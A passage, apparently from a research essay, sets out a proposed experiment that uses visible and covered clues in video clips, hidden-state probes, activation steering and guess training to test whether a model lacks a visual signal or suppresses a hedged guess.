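One experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would make three versions of each clip. The first would show the clue, such as the glue gun on the floor, and the second would have the clue covered. The third would have an irrelevant object of the same size covered instead, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the cover. Before any guess training, they would train a probe on the model's hidden states to tell whether the clue is visible, and test it on new scenes. They would then steer the model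 along the direction that separates visible clues from covered ones, using a prompt that allows guessing. Finally, they would give a copy of the model the guess training.

If steering alone produced "probably" followed by a sensible guess when the clue was visible, the model already had the response and something was suppressing it. If steering produced no such guesses, but the trained copy hedged on the clips where the earlier probe had detected a clue, the model had the signal but had to be taught the response. If no probe worked until after the training, the signal had been missing. The steering result would be the hardest to interpret, because Sadeghi and Becker showed that the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best controls the reply. If steering produced no hedges, that would be weak evidence until the researchers had tried several directions.
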